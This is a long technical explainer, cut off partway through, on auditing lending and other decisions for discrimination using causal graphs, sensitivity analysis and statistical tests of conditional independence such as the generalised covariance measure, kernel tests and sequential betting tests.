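- In the repayment-first graph, group affects repayment and repayment affects the credit record. Employers check credit records when they set pay, and also pay one group more, so credit record and group both affect income.

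| | Income-first graph | Repayment-first graph |
|---|---|---|
| Group (A) | +1 or −1, equally likely | +1 or −1, equally likely |
| Income | Normal, centred on A + 1 with probability s(A), otherwise on A − 1 | A + credit record |
| Repayment (Y) | +1 with probability s(income), otherwise −1 | +1 with probability s(A), otherwise −1 |
| Credit record | Income − A | Normal, centred on Y |
| Most accurate score | Income | A + credit record |

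Here s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), and every normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1.

Both graphs produce the same joint distribution. For example, for someone in group −1 with an income of 0.5 and a credit record of 1.5, the chance of repayment in the income-first graph is s(0.5), or 73%. In the repayment-first graph, the odds of repayment in group −1 start at e^(−2), or 0.135 to 1. A credit record of 1.5 is about 20 times as likely for someone who repays as for someone who defaults, which raises the odds to 2.7 to 1, also a 73% chance.

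Group influences the income-first score only through income, so anyone who accepts the use of income has no reason to object to that score. The repayment-first score adds two points for belonging to the favoured group and also depends on group through repayment and the credit record, and neither route passes through income. An experiment that changed people's group while holding their income fixed would change the repayment-first score but not the income-first score. The lender's records, however, are identical under the two scores.

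However, because income equals group plus credit record in both graphs, a lender in the repayment-first graph could read the score directly from the income column. Every path from group to score would then pass through income, and the unresolved discrimination would disappear, even though every applicant's score would stay the same. Whether this score shows unresolved discrimination therefore depends on how the lender computes it, which the lender can check in its own code.

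The credit record is a stronger example. Kilbertus and colleagues show that it is the most accurate predictor satisfying separation in both graphs. If repayment is the only allowed variable, there is no unresolved discrimination in the repayment-first graph, because group affects the credit record only through repayment. In the income-first graph there is unresolved discrimination, because none of group's influence on the record passes through repayment. The lender reads the score from the same column in both cases, so inspecting the code would not show which graph is correct.

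### The faithfulness objection

The income-first graph implies that repayment is independent of group given income, and the repayment-first graph implies that the credit record is independent of group given repayment. Both independences hold in the shared distribution, but each graph implies only one, so the distribution is not faithful to either graph. If the bureau subtracted 0.9 × A from income instead of A, the credit record would depend on group among people who repaid, and the data would no longer fit the repayment-first graph.

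One can therefore object that the theorem relies on coincidences. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that observed data reveal unresolved discrimination under certain established conditions. But they reply that violations of faithfulness are not pathological, because they arise naturally when people design predictors. For example, their own remedy for proxy discrimination gives a classifier access to the proxy so that one influence exactly cancels another.

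This reply is convincing for predictions and engineered features, such as an income figure adjusted by group. It is weaker for variables that nobody designed, since employers are unlikely to set pay at exactly the level that makes the two graphs match. But an auditor with a limited sample may not be able to tell an approximate match from an exact one.

### Passing the test with a direct influence

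The coin-flip example from Bhadane and colleagues, in which applicants get in on heads if their codes for sex and department match and on tails if they differ, shows how fragile an exact cancellation can be. With men coded 0, and a coin that lands heads with probability p, the admission rates are:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Department 0 | p | 1 − p |
| Department 1 | 1 − p | p |

With a fair coin (p = 0.5), all four admission rates are 50%, so they don't reveal the influence of sex. If p is 0.6, department 0 admits 60% of men and 40% of women, department 1 does the reverse, and a test with enough applicants will detect the dependence. If p is 0.51, the gap is only two percentage points, and detecting it would take thousands of applicants.

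Data on more applicants does not help when positivity fails, as in the example where only men apply. If the department admits 10% of them and its rule would admit 90% of women, no one can detect this effect of 80 percentage points from the records.

If a dataset contains no low-income men, positivity fails for low-income applicants, but an auditor can still compare high-income men and women and report no dependence. This is one reason Bhadane and colleagues call fairness "undecidable" when a test does not reject independence.

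*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) cites a general result behind these examples, the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that observed data alone almost never determine counterfactual probabilities. Any conclusion about causes therefore needs assumptions beyond the data, usually in the form of a graph.

### Learning the graph from the data

Causal discovery algorithms try to learn the graph from the data, often by testing for conditional independences. But different graphs can imply the same independences. For example, A → C → Y, A ← C ← Y and A ← C → Y all imply A ⊥ Y | C and no other independence. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent.

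The direction of a single arrow can decide the verdict, as Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) explain in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*. Suppose that the protected attribute in the lender's original table were marital status, with married people in place of men and unmarried people in place of women. The lender approves 60% of married and 40% of unmarried borrowers, but the two groups have equal approval rates at each income. If marriage affects income, the total effect of marriage on approval is the whole gap, 20 percentage points. If income affects whether people marry, income is a confounder, and the total effect is

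Σ_c [P(R = 1 | married, c) − P(R = 1 | unmarried, c)] × P(c),

where c stands for an income band. Every term is zero, so there is no effect. The counts are the same in both cases.

Binkytė and colleagues first tried several algorithms on 100,000 simulated records with six variables and a known graph. The PC algorithm, which uses independence tests, its extension FCI, and GES, which scores how well each graph fits, all failed to determine the direction of three arrows. No amount of data would have been enough, because reversing some of the arrows and adjusting the strengths gives the same distribution. A fourth algorithm, LiNGAM, directed every arrow, but it got the graph right only when the noise was uniform and not when it was normally distributed, because it assumes the noise is not normal.

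They then used two datasets common in fairness research. One contains records from Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica collected to study COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The other is the Adult census data. They gave the algorithms only a rough time order as background knowledge. One of the algorithms, SBCN, was designed for studying discrimination. Positive numbers mean a disadvantage for non-white defendants or for women.

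| | COMPAS data: race and violent reoffending | Adult data: sex and income |
|---|---|---|
| Direct arrow from attribute to outcome | PC and FCI find one; GES and SBCN do not | Only SBCN finds one |
| Total effect | 0.050 to 0.125, depending on the graph | 0.157 or 0.196 with GES, depending on one arrow |
| Indirect effect through variables treated as proxies | −0.064 to 0.096 with PC | −0.003 to 0.184 with PC and FCI |

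In the COMPAS data, reversing the arrow between race and age changed the indirect effect from 0.096 to −0.064. So even a single algorithm's output was compatible with discrimination both against non-white defendants and in their favour.

Some of this variation comes from arrows that are clearly wrong, such as one from race to age. The algorithms considered that arrow only because race, sex and age shared the same place in the time order. Better background knowledge would narrow the ranges, but it would not resolve the disagreement about a direct arrow, and a finding of direct discrimination depends on that arrow.

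Separate studies of the Adult data also disagree about how much of the effect of sex is direct. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) used a graph from the PC algorithm and found a direct effect of 0.025, below its threshold of 0.05, and an indirect effect of 0.175 through marital status. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) assumed a causal structure and attributed about 16 of the 19 percentage points between women and men to the direct effect. Later work on causal discovery has not settled the disagreement. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) ran three algorithms on the same dataset and reports that the graph from GES still had unresolved arrows.

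An auditor can report a result that covers all the graphs that fit the data instead of picking one. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) do this in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*. Their method uses FCI to find the graphs compatible with the data and removes those that contradict domain knowledge. For each remaining graph, it draws many causal models that fit the records and computes the fairness measure in each, then pools the results into one interval. They apply the method to COMPAS scores and find that the higher scores of African-American defendants reflect a spurious effect, meaning an association through common causes, and that being older directly lowers the score. The interval is only as reliable as the initial list of graphs, which depends on FCI's independence tests.

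### The Standard Fairness Model

A different reply is to ask for less of the graph. Plečko and Bareinboim propose a template, the Standard Fairness Model, that sorts all variables into four groups:

- the protected attribute;
- confounders, which the attribute does not affect but which may share causes with it;
- mediators, which the attribute may affect;
- the outcome, which may be a recorded target or a decision.

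In the template for COMPAS, age and gender are confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge are mediators. With race and the outcome, there are seven variables, and a full graph would have to specify the arrow, if any, between each of the 21 pairs. The template leaves open the arrows among the confounders and among the mediators, so nobody has to decide, for example, whether juvenile offences affect the degree of the charge.

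The model divides the gap between two groups into direct, indirect and spurious effects. All three come from one formula, here in the version that Plečko (2026) gives in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, simplified to a single decision-maker:

Σ_{z,m} P(R = 1 | a₁, z, m) × P(m | a₂, z) × P(z | a₃),

where z stands for the confounders and m for the mediators. An analyst can set the protected attribute to different values for the direct route (a₁), the route through the mediators (a₂) and the association through the confounders (a₃).

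The lender's second classifier, whose bonus for women offsets men's higher incomes, shows how the formula works. It has one mediator, income, and no confounders. If the lender applied men's approval rates at each income level to women, without changing the women's incomes, it would approve 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30% of them instead of 50%. The direct effect of changing from woman to man is therefore −20 percentage points. Then giving the women men's incomes would raise approvals to 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50%, an indirect effect of +20 points.

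These calculations assume that no hidden common cause links the groups of variables, except for the permitted link between the attribute and the confounders. The template reduces the number of causal judgements, but a few contested ones remain, including which group each variable belongs to. Plečko and Bareinboim mention zip code as an example of a confounder, but race may well affect where a person can live, in which case zip code is a mediator. Reclassifying it would turn part of the spurious effect into an indirect one, with no change in the data.

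Researchers have recently applied the Standard Fairness Model to language models. An ordinary classifier replaces only the process that produces the outcome, while a generative model may also encode its own relationships between race and income or health. Plečko extends the formula to separate these sources, and uses it to study racial bias in relation to substance abuse and chronic disease, and sex bias in relation to income. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) also adopts the Standard Fairness Model.

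### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis drops the assumption that there are no hidden confounders and measures how much they could affect the result. Suppose loan officers approve 60% of women and 50% of men at a given income, and an auditor suspects bias against men. The officers also know each applicant's education, which is missing from the auditor's data. Education raises income, and women earn less than men with the same education, so women at this income tend to be better educated. If a degree adds 50 percentage points to the chance of approval, and the share of people with degrees is 20 points higher among these women, education explains the whole gap, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If a degree adds only 25 points, the shares would have to differ by 40 points to explain the gap. An auditor who finds both combinations implausible can still conclude that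 the officers are biased against men.

Equal approval rates need the same scrutiny. If the officers approved 60% of both sexes and education worked as in the first case, they would approve women 10 points less often than equally educated men.

*Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) distinguishes two approaches. Some methods calculate how strong the confounding must be to explain an effect away, as in the loan example. Others assume a strength, often written Γ, and calculate the range of effects compatible with it. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) explains that this range shrinks to a single value when the analyst assumes there is no hidden confounding.

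*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) develops tools of this kind for counterfactual fairness and tries them on data about law students and staff of Britain's National Health Service. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) does the same for the three effects in the Standard Fairness Model. Its tools allow for hidden causes that the protected attribute shares with the outcome, the mediators or the recorded confounders. Γ limits how far a hidden cause's distribution among people observed with a given value of the attribute can differ from its distribution under an intervention that sets the attribute to that value.

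Schröder and colleagues also train a predictor to keep the worst case within these limits close to zero. They compared it on simulated data with an unconstrained predictor and with one trained to be fair on the assumption that nothing was hidden. These are the average bounds over five runs at one level of hidden confounding:

| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
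| Fair if nothing is hidden | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

The predictor that did not account for hidden confounding still had a direct effect of about 0.05, although this varied by about the same amount between runs. Schröder and colleagues also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders from a survey of American inmates. The unconstrained model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while their own model predicted similar sentences for both groups. The true causal effects in the survey are unknown, so the bounds can only be checked in the simulations.

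The bounds contain the true effect only if Γ is large enough, and since its value can't be determined from the data, someone has to judge it from knowledge of the field or a rule of thumb. Schröder and colleagues' model also omits an important kind of confounder. Bhadane and colleagues point out that all the hidden causes in the model affect the protected attribute, whereas in university admissions a more likely confounder is something like technical skill, which affects both the choice of department and the admission decision.

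A conclusion can hold under a wide range of assumptions. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) reports a ruling of non-compliance with a threshold of 0.05. Under the strongest confounding it considered, 1.5 on its scale, the lower end of the 95% interval was about 0.21, still above the threshold. Readers have to judge whether 1.5 is strong for the case in question.

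A similar analysis applies to errors in the data. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) calculates how far the values of group fairness criteria could shift if a given share of recorded targets were wrong or a given share of the population were missing from the data.

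## Statistical theory: how conditional independence is tested and why no test works everywhere

The results so far concern what an unlimited number of records would show. An auditor has a limited sample, in which men and women with the same income will have slightly different approval rates by chance, even if the lender treats them alike. A statistical test checks whether the difference is too large for chance to explain. It starts from a null hypothesis, here A ⊥ R | W, and computes a test statistic, which tends to be larger when the null hypothesis is false. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is no higher than a level the auditor chose in advance, usually 5%.

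A test is valid if its false rejection rate never exceeds the chosen level for any distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis. Its power is the chance that it rejects when there is dependence. Validity alone is easy to achieve. A test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time is valid at the 5% level, but its power is also 5%.

The 2026 survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* sorts the common tests into six families, from contingency tables to machine learning. For an auditor, it matters a lot whether the variable held fixed takes a few values or varies continuously.

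### When the allowed variable takes few values

If income has only two recorded values, low and high, the auditor can compare men and women within each income band, or stratum. The chi-squared statistic for one stratum is

Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count,

where the sum runs over approved men, refused men, approved women and refused women. The expected count of approved men, for example, is the number of men times the number of approvals, divided by the number of people in the stratum. Adding up the statistics for all the strata gives one test of conditional independence.

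Here is an invented sample in which the gaps have opposite signs:

| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Gap, men minus women | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | +20 points | 8 |
| High | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | −20 points | 8 |

Every expected count is 50 and every observed count differs from it by 10, so each of the four counts in a stratum contributes 10²/50 = 2. The total for both strata is 16. With two strata, the threshold at the 5% level is 5.99, so the test rejects conditional independence, with a p-value of about 0.0003.

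The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test combines the strata differently. Let a_k be the number of approved men in stratum k, E_k the expected number, and V_k the variance of a_k under independence. The statistic is

[Σ_k (a_k − E_k)]² / Σ_k V_k, where V_k = (men × women × approved × refused) / (N_k² (N_k − 1))

and N_k is the number of people in the stratum. The differences are added before they are squared, so they can cancel. In the example they are +10 and −10, the statistic is zero, and no sample size would make this test reject if the gaps stayed equal and opposite.

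The averaging helps when the gaps favor the same group. Suppose the lender approved 56 of 100 men and 44 of 100 women in both bands. The summed chi-squared statistic would be 5.76, just below its threshold of 5.99. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel statistic would be 5.73, well above its threshold of 3.84, because it combines the evidence into a single comparison. An auditor should choose between the two tests before seeing the results, since running both and reporting the smaller p-value would raise the false rejection rate.

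The thresholds for both tests are approximations, which can be poor when counts are small. A permutation test avoids these approximations. The auditor shuffles the labels "man" and "woman" within each stratum, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this for every possible rearrangement or, in practice, a few thousand random ones. The p-value is the share of rearrangements whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one.

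For example, suppose a band contains three men, all approved, and three women, all refused. There are 20 ways to assign three labels of each kind to six people. Only two of them separate the decisions completely, the observed assignment and its mirror image, so the p-value is 10%. If a second band shows the same pattern, there are 20 × 20 = 400 joint rearrangements. Four of them give a summed chi-squared statistic as large as the observed one, so the p-value falls to 1%.

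Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that this test is valid at any sample size and with any statistic. If sex and decision are independent within each stratum, every assignment of that stratum's labels to its members is equally likely, so the observed assignment is no more likely than any other to give an extreme statistic. The test's power depends on how many people share a value of W. A stratum with only women adds no power, because shuffling identical labels leaves the data unchanged. If every person has a different income, each stratum contains one person and the test can never reject independence.

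Strata also contain fewer people when there are many allowed variables. Athey, Nareklishvili and Spiess (2025), in *Debiased Conditional Independence Tests for Causal Effects*, point out that the number of strata grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 strata, so a file of 2,000 borrowers would average about two people per stratum.

### Why a continuous variable is harder

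When almost everyone has a different income, incomes can be grouped into bands, but sex and decision can be dependent within a band even if they are independent at every exact income. For instance, men in the band from £20,000 to £30,000 may earn more on average than the women, and a lender that considers only income will then approve a larger share of the men.

Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the damage on the assumption that the share of women changes smoothly with income. The false rejection rate of a permutation test within bands is at most

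α + L h √(2n),

where α is the chosen level, h is the width of the bands, n is the number of people, and L measures how quickly the distribution of sex changes with income. Suppose the share of women falls steadily from 60% to 40% as income rises by £20,000, and 2,000 borrowers are spread evenly over that range. To keep the extra term down to one percentage point, the bands would have to be about £22 wide, with about two people in each. This is a worst-case guarantee, and wider bands may do little harm, but without the smoothness assumption there would be no guarantee at all.

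Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that every useful test needs some assumption of this kind. Their theorem concerns a continuous W:

If a test rejects with probability at most α for every continuous distribution in which A ⊥ R | W, then it also rejects with probability at most α for every continuous distribution in which A and R are dependent given W.

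Such a test is no better than rejecting at random at any sample size. The result still applies when A and R are categories, such as sex and approval, as long as W is continuous. Plain independence, R ⊥ A, does not have this problem, because an auditor can shuffle the labels across the whole file.

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a normally distributed number C. Two other variables each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus their own random noise, which has a standard deviation of 1. The digit varies much more than the noise, so the correlation between the two variables is about 0.89. Once C is known exactly, the digit is fixed and only the separate noise varies, so the two variables are conditionally independent given C. But nobody records C to thirty decimal places, and among cases whose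 values of C agree to twenty places, the correlation is still 0.89. C therefore appears irrelevant, and the two variables appear strongly dependent.

A test that rejects independence here is wrong, but one that doesn't reject will also miss the dependence when C really is irrelevant, because the data look the same. Shah and Peters show that every conditionally dependent distribution has a conditionally independent look-alike of this sort.

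Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof of a closely related version, for tests that are valid for every distribution, continuous or not. They start with a population in which the lender favours men at every income, draw a very long list of M people from it, and treat the list as a new population. No two people on the list have the same income, so income identifies each person and thus determines their sex and the lender's decision. Sex and decision are therefore trivially independent given income, and a valid test must reject at most 5% of the time on samples from the list.

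A sample of n people from the list looks just like a sample from the original population unless someone appears in it twice. The chance of a repeat is at most n(n − 1)/(2M), where M is the length of the list. For a sample of 2,000 people and a list of two billion, that chance is at most 0.1%, so the test's power in the original population is at most 5.1%. A long enough list brings this limit as close to 5% as we like.

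The theorem still allows useful tests if we can rule out part of the null hypothesis. For example, we can easily rule out a lender whose decisions depend on the thirtieth decimal place of income. He et al. doubt that such extreme cases explain why conditional independence tests so often fail in practice, and attribute the failures to ordinary regression errors.

### The generalised covariance measure

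Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumptions are easier to judge, because they mainly concern how well two regressions predict. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let R be 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The test has four steps:

1. Regress A on W to estimate the share of women at each income, f(W).
2. Regress R on W to estimate the approval rate at each income, g(W).
3. For each applicant, multiply the two residuals: V = (A − f(W)) × (R − g(W)).
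4. Compute T = √n × (mean of V) / (standard deviation of V), and at the 5% level reject if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

In the low-income band of the earlier example, half the applicants are women and the lender approves half of all applicants. V is 0.25 for an approved woman (0.5 × 0.5) or a refused man (−0.5 × −0.5), and −0.25 for a refused woman or an approved man. Since the lender approves only 40% of the women but 60% of the men, negative values are more common, and the mean is −0.05. The standard deviation is about 0.245, so for these 200 applicants T is about −2.9, and the test rejects conditional independence.

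With linear regressions, the generalised covariance measure resembles the older test of partial correlation, which also correlates residuals but uses a different denominator. Suppose that two variables, such as the size of a loan and the time taken to approve it, both vary more at high incomes but are otherwise unrelated. Their residuals have zero covariance but are not independent, because large residuals tend to occur together. Shah and Peters show that common tests of partial correlation have the wrong false rejection rate in such a case. A test of whether the residuals are fully independent has the same problem. The generalised covariance measure corrects for it by dividing by the standard deviation of the products of the residuals.

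The regressions do not have to be perfect. Each residual is real variation plus regression error, and the main source of bias in V is the product of the two regressions' errors. For the test to be valid in large samples, the product of their mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n. It is enough for each mean squared error to shrink faster than 1/√n, which many standard regression methods achieve when the true relationships are reasonably smooth.

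The rate matters because more data helps only if the regressions improve with it. Suppose both regressions are wrong by five percentage points in the same direction at every income. The product of these errors adds 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 to the mean of V. With 200 applicants, chance alone moves the mean by about 0.017, so the bias makes little difference. With 40,000 applicants, chance moves it by only about 0.0012, and a test with the same regression errors would reject independence about half the time even when it holds.

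If the protected attribute, such as race, has several categories, the auditor can compute T for each category and use the largest absolute value. Comparing that value with 1.96 would produce too many false rejections, so Shah and Peters find the threshold by simulating the largest of several correlated normal variables.

Even with perfect regressions, the test can detect only an average covariance across incomes. In the sample with opposite gaps, the mean of V is −0.05 in one band and +0.05 in the other, so T is zero.

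### The kernel test

The kernel-based conditional independence test, or KCI, can detect dependence that changes sign, because it compares applicants in pairs. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two values are. A common choice for income is

k(w, w′) = exp(−(w − w′)² / (2ℓ²)),

which is 1 for identical incomes and close to 0 for incomes much further apart than the length ℓ. For a yes-or-no attribute and a yes-or-no decision, with the simplest kernels for both, the statistic is the average over all pairs of different applicants i and j of

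k(W_i, W_j) × V_i × V_j.

In the sample with opposite gaps, the product V_i × V_j averages about 0.05² = 0.0025 for two applicants from the same band and −0.0025 for two from different bands. If the kernel is 1 within a band and 0 between bands, only the positive products count, and the statistic is about 0.00125. If ℓ is so long that the kernel is 1 for every pair, the positive and negative products cancel.

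With these simple kernels and an infinite ℓ, KCI measures the square of the average covariance that the generalised covariance measure estimates, which is why He and colleagues describe that measure as "nearly" a special case of KCI. A weighted version of the covariance measure multiplies each V by a weight that depends on W. Weights of −1 for low incomes and +1 for high incomes would make it detect the opposite gaps in the example.

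KCI can also look beyond averages. He and colleagues prove that A ⊥ R | W holds exactly when

E[ w(W) × (f(A) − E[f(A) | W]) × (g(R) − E[g(R) | W]) ] = 0

for all functions f, g and w with finite variance. Suitable kernels, including the one above, check a rich enough collection of these functions to detect any dependence in principle. If the decision is a credit limit, for instance, the test can notice that women's limits vary more than men's even when the averages are equal. For approve-or-refuse decisions and two sexes, the choices of f and g make no difference, because any function of a two-valued variable is linear in it. Only the weighting by income matters.

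*Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (2012) introduced the test and obtained its rejection threshold either by simulation or from a gamma approximation to the statistic's distribution under independence. The threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size. If errors in the regressions do not shrink as n grows, they leave a constant bias in the statistic, and with enough data the test will almost certainly reject independence even when it holds.

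He et al. show that the difficulty of conditional independence testing lies entirely in regression. Given the true conditional averages of the kernel features of A and R, one could build a KCI test that is valid at any sample size and whose power approaches 100% as the data grow. This does not contradict Shah and Peters' theorem, because knowing those averages rules out part of the null hypothesis.

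The auditor also has to choose ℓ. If it is too long, dependence of opposite signs cancels, and if it is too short, too few pairs count. The best ℓ for predicting approval from income may be poor for detecting unfairness, since approval rates may rise slowly with income while the gap between men and women changes over a narrow range. He et al. suggest choosing the ℓ that maximizes the estimated power on a separate part of the data. But this can pick out patterns left by regression errors, which leads to more false rejections.

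### When the distribution of the attribute is known

The conditional randomisation test avoids regression by assuming that P(A | W) is known. *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced it as a way to find which of many variables are related to an outcome. The auditor leaves each applicant's income and decision as they are, but replaces the applicant's sex with a random draw from P(A | W). If 60% of applicants at some income are women, each applicant at that income has a 60% chance of receiving the label "woman". The auditor repeats this B times, computes the statistic T* for each artificial file, and finds

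p = (1 + number of files with T* ≥ T) / (1 + B).

If A ⊥ R | W, the real labels are one more draw of the same kind, so the test is valid for any sample size and any statistic. The auditor could use the error of a complicated machine learning model as T without knowing its statistical properties.

An experimenter who assigns the attribute, for example by putting names on fictitious applications at random, knows P(A | W) exactly. Otherwise someone has to estimate it. This may still be easier than modelling the decisions, because the estimate can use files with no recorded decision. A lender could estimate the share of women at each income from all its applications and then test a small number of decisions.

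An error in the estimate of P(A | W) can raise the false rejection rate. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) bounds the increase in terms of that error. It also proposes a variant that rearranges the existing labels instead of drawing new ones, and favours rearrangements that fit the estimated relationship between A and W. In the worst case, the error raises the variant's false rejection rate no more than it raises the randomisation test's.

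### Predicting the group from the decisions

A lender may make several decisions about each applicant, such as whether to approve the loan, how much to lend and at what rate. Testing each one separately requires a correction for multiple tests. Athey and colleagues turn the question round and ask whether the decisions help to predict the applicant's group:

P(A = 1 | R, W) = P(A = 1 | W).

This is equivalent to A ⊥ R | W, and R can now contain any number of decisions because the model predicts only one binary variable. Athey and colleagues developed the approach to find the effects of treatments such as job training, but note that it works for conditional independence with any binary variable.

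When P(A | W) has to be estimated, one of their tests, based on double residuals, works as follows:

1. Split the file into three parts.
2. On the first part, train a model that predicts the group from the decisions and the allowed variables. Call its prediction q(R, W).
3. On the second part, train a model that predicts the group from the allowed variables alone, e(W), and another that predicts q from the allowed variables alone, m(W).
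4. On the third part, compute the average of (A − e) × (q − m), and reject if it is large compared with its standard error.

The first factor is the part of group membership that income does not explain, and the second is what the decisions add to the prediction. If the models are accurate, the average product at a given W equals the variance of q there. This cannot be negative, so gaps of opposite signs add up rather than cancel. In the example, at low incomes an approved applicant has a 40% chance of being a woman and a refused applicant has a 60% chance. At high incomes the chances are reversed. The variance of q is 0.01 in both bands, so the average product across them is also 0.01.

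The test is "debiased" because a small error in e or m has only a second-order effect on the result when the null hypothesis is true. Flexible machine learning methods can therefore be used to estimate e and m, as long as their typical error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). A poor model for q reduces the test's power, but the test remains valid in large samples.

When independence holds, q, e and m are all equal, so with perfect models the product would be exactly zero for everyone and would have no variance to divide by. Athey and colleagues add random noise to the statistic so that the usual normal threshold applies. They recommend keeping the noise small because its size can affect the results in small samples.

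Where positivity nearly fails, as at an income where almost every applicant is a man, applicants count for little in this average. That protects the test from extreme weights, but the test may miss unfairness that occurs mainly at such incomes. Rejecting conditional independence also doesn't show the size or direction of the gap, so the auditor must estimate both separately.

### Looking at the data more than once

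An auditor monitoring a lender may want to retest as new decisions arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Doing this with ordinary p-values makes false rejections more likely than the stated significance level. If the auditor tests all the data collected so far at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false rejection is about 19%.

Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*, study tests that permit any number of looks. The idea resembles betting. The auditor starts with £1 and a model that predicts the lender's decision from sex and income. For each new applicant, the auditor draws a dummy sex from P(A | W) and compares the model's loss, or prediction error, when it uses the real sex and when it uses the dummy. The auditor's money is then multiplied by

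1 + λ × (loss with the dummy sex − loss with the real sex),

where the losses lie between 0 and 1, and λ, also between 0 and 1, is the share of the money at stake. If A ⊥ R | W, the real and dummy sexes are interchangeable, so the expected multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. The chance that a series of fair bets ever turns £1 into £20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every applicant and reject at the 5% level as soon as the money reaches £20.

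For low-income applicants in the example, the best model predicts approval for men and refusal for women. It is wrong 40% of the time with the real sex and 50% with a dummy. The best stake is λ = 0.2, at which the money grows by about 1% per applicant and typically reaches £20 after about 300 applicants. The model may learn from earlier applicants as the test goes on. Because it uses income as well as sex, it can learn approval gaps that favour men in one income band and women in another.

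Like the randomisation test, this one is exact only if P(A | W) is known. Earlier bounds on the extra false rejections were for the worst possible statistic. Reyero-Lobo and colleagues obtain a smaller bound for statistics based on a model's loss. Their bound depends on the error in P(A | W) multiplied by how much the fitted model still relies on A. If A ⊥ R | W, a well-trained model learns not to rely on sex, so a badly drawn dummy makes hardly any difference. In one linear example, the excess per applicant falls in proportion to 1/n² instead of 1/√n. Because the excesses add up over the whole audit, their total stays bounded at the faster rate, whereas it could grow without limit at the slower one.

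*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) recommends sequential tests for monitoring healthcare models and resource allocation in a public health crisis, where waiting for a fixed sample size may be unacceptable. It gives a test of group fairness whose power approaches 100% as data accumulate.

### What a non-rejection means

These tests take independence as the null hypothesis, so they treat the lender's classifier as fair unless there is enough evidence against it. Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues (2020), in *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness*, explicitly define the null hypothesis as "the classifier h is fair". Their test covers versions of separation and equal opportunity. It measures how far the features in the data would have to move for the classifier to satisfy the criterion, and rejects the null hypothesis if that distance is too large to attribute to chance.

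When a test fails to reject, the classifier may be fair, or the sample may be too small. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women with the same income. With 100 men and 100 women in the sample, a chi-squared test at the 5% level has about 80% power. With 20 of each, the power is only about 25%, so the lender would pass three times out of four. If a lender passes whenever the test fails to reject, it benefits from supplying less data.

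An auditor who wants to show that a lender is fair has to reverse the hypotheses. No finite sample can prove that a gap is exactly zero, so the auditor first sets a tolerance, such as five percentage points. The auditor then runs an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the gap is at least five points in either direction. Rejecting it shows that the gap is smaller. For a single gap at the 5% level, a simple version rejects when the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the tolerance.

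Equivalence tests need much more data. With 100 men and 100 women, and exactly 50% of each group approved, the 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −12 to +12 points. These data are compatible with perfect equality but can't establish that the true gap is within five points. To have an 80% chance of establishing that when the true gap is zero, the auditor would need about 1,700 men and 1,700 women. *New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables* (2026) covers tables with more categories, and its simulations use a tolerance of 0.2 on a measure of distance from independence. An auditor could apply such a test within each stratum.

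The tolerance has to apply to each stratum because an average would again hide opposite gaps. With enough data, a lender with gaps of +20 and −20 points could show that its average gap was within five points, or even one. Requiring every stratum to pass prevents this but lowers the power further. If a lender treats men and women exactly alike and has an 80% chance of passing in each of five income bands, it would pass in all five only about a third of the time.

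## Simulation studies: how often the tests err

With real records, researchers cannot tell whether a rejection is correct, because they don't know the true dependence. In a simulation, they write the program that generates the data, so they decide whether the protected attribute and the decision are conditionally independent. Running a test on many generated datasets estimates its false rejection rate or, if the program includes dependence, its power. These estimates have a margin of error. If a test's true false rejection rate is 5%, 100 runs will usually give a figure between 1% and 9%, and 500 runs a figure between 3% and 7%.

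### How regression errors cause false rejections

He and colleagues simulated the kernel test, KCI, with a few hundred records. In their simplest set-up, the variable held fixed, W, follows a normal distribution, and A and R are numbers instead of categories:

A = cos(W) + 0.1 × noise, R = exp(W) + 0.1 × noise.

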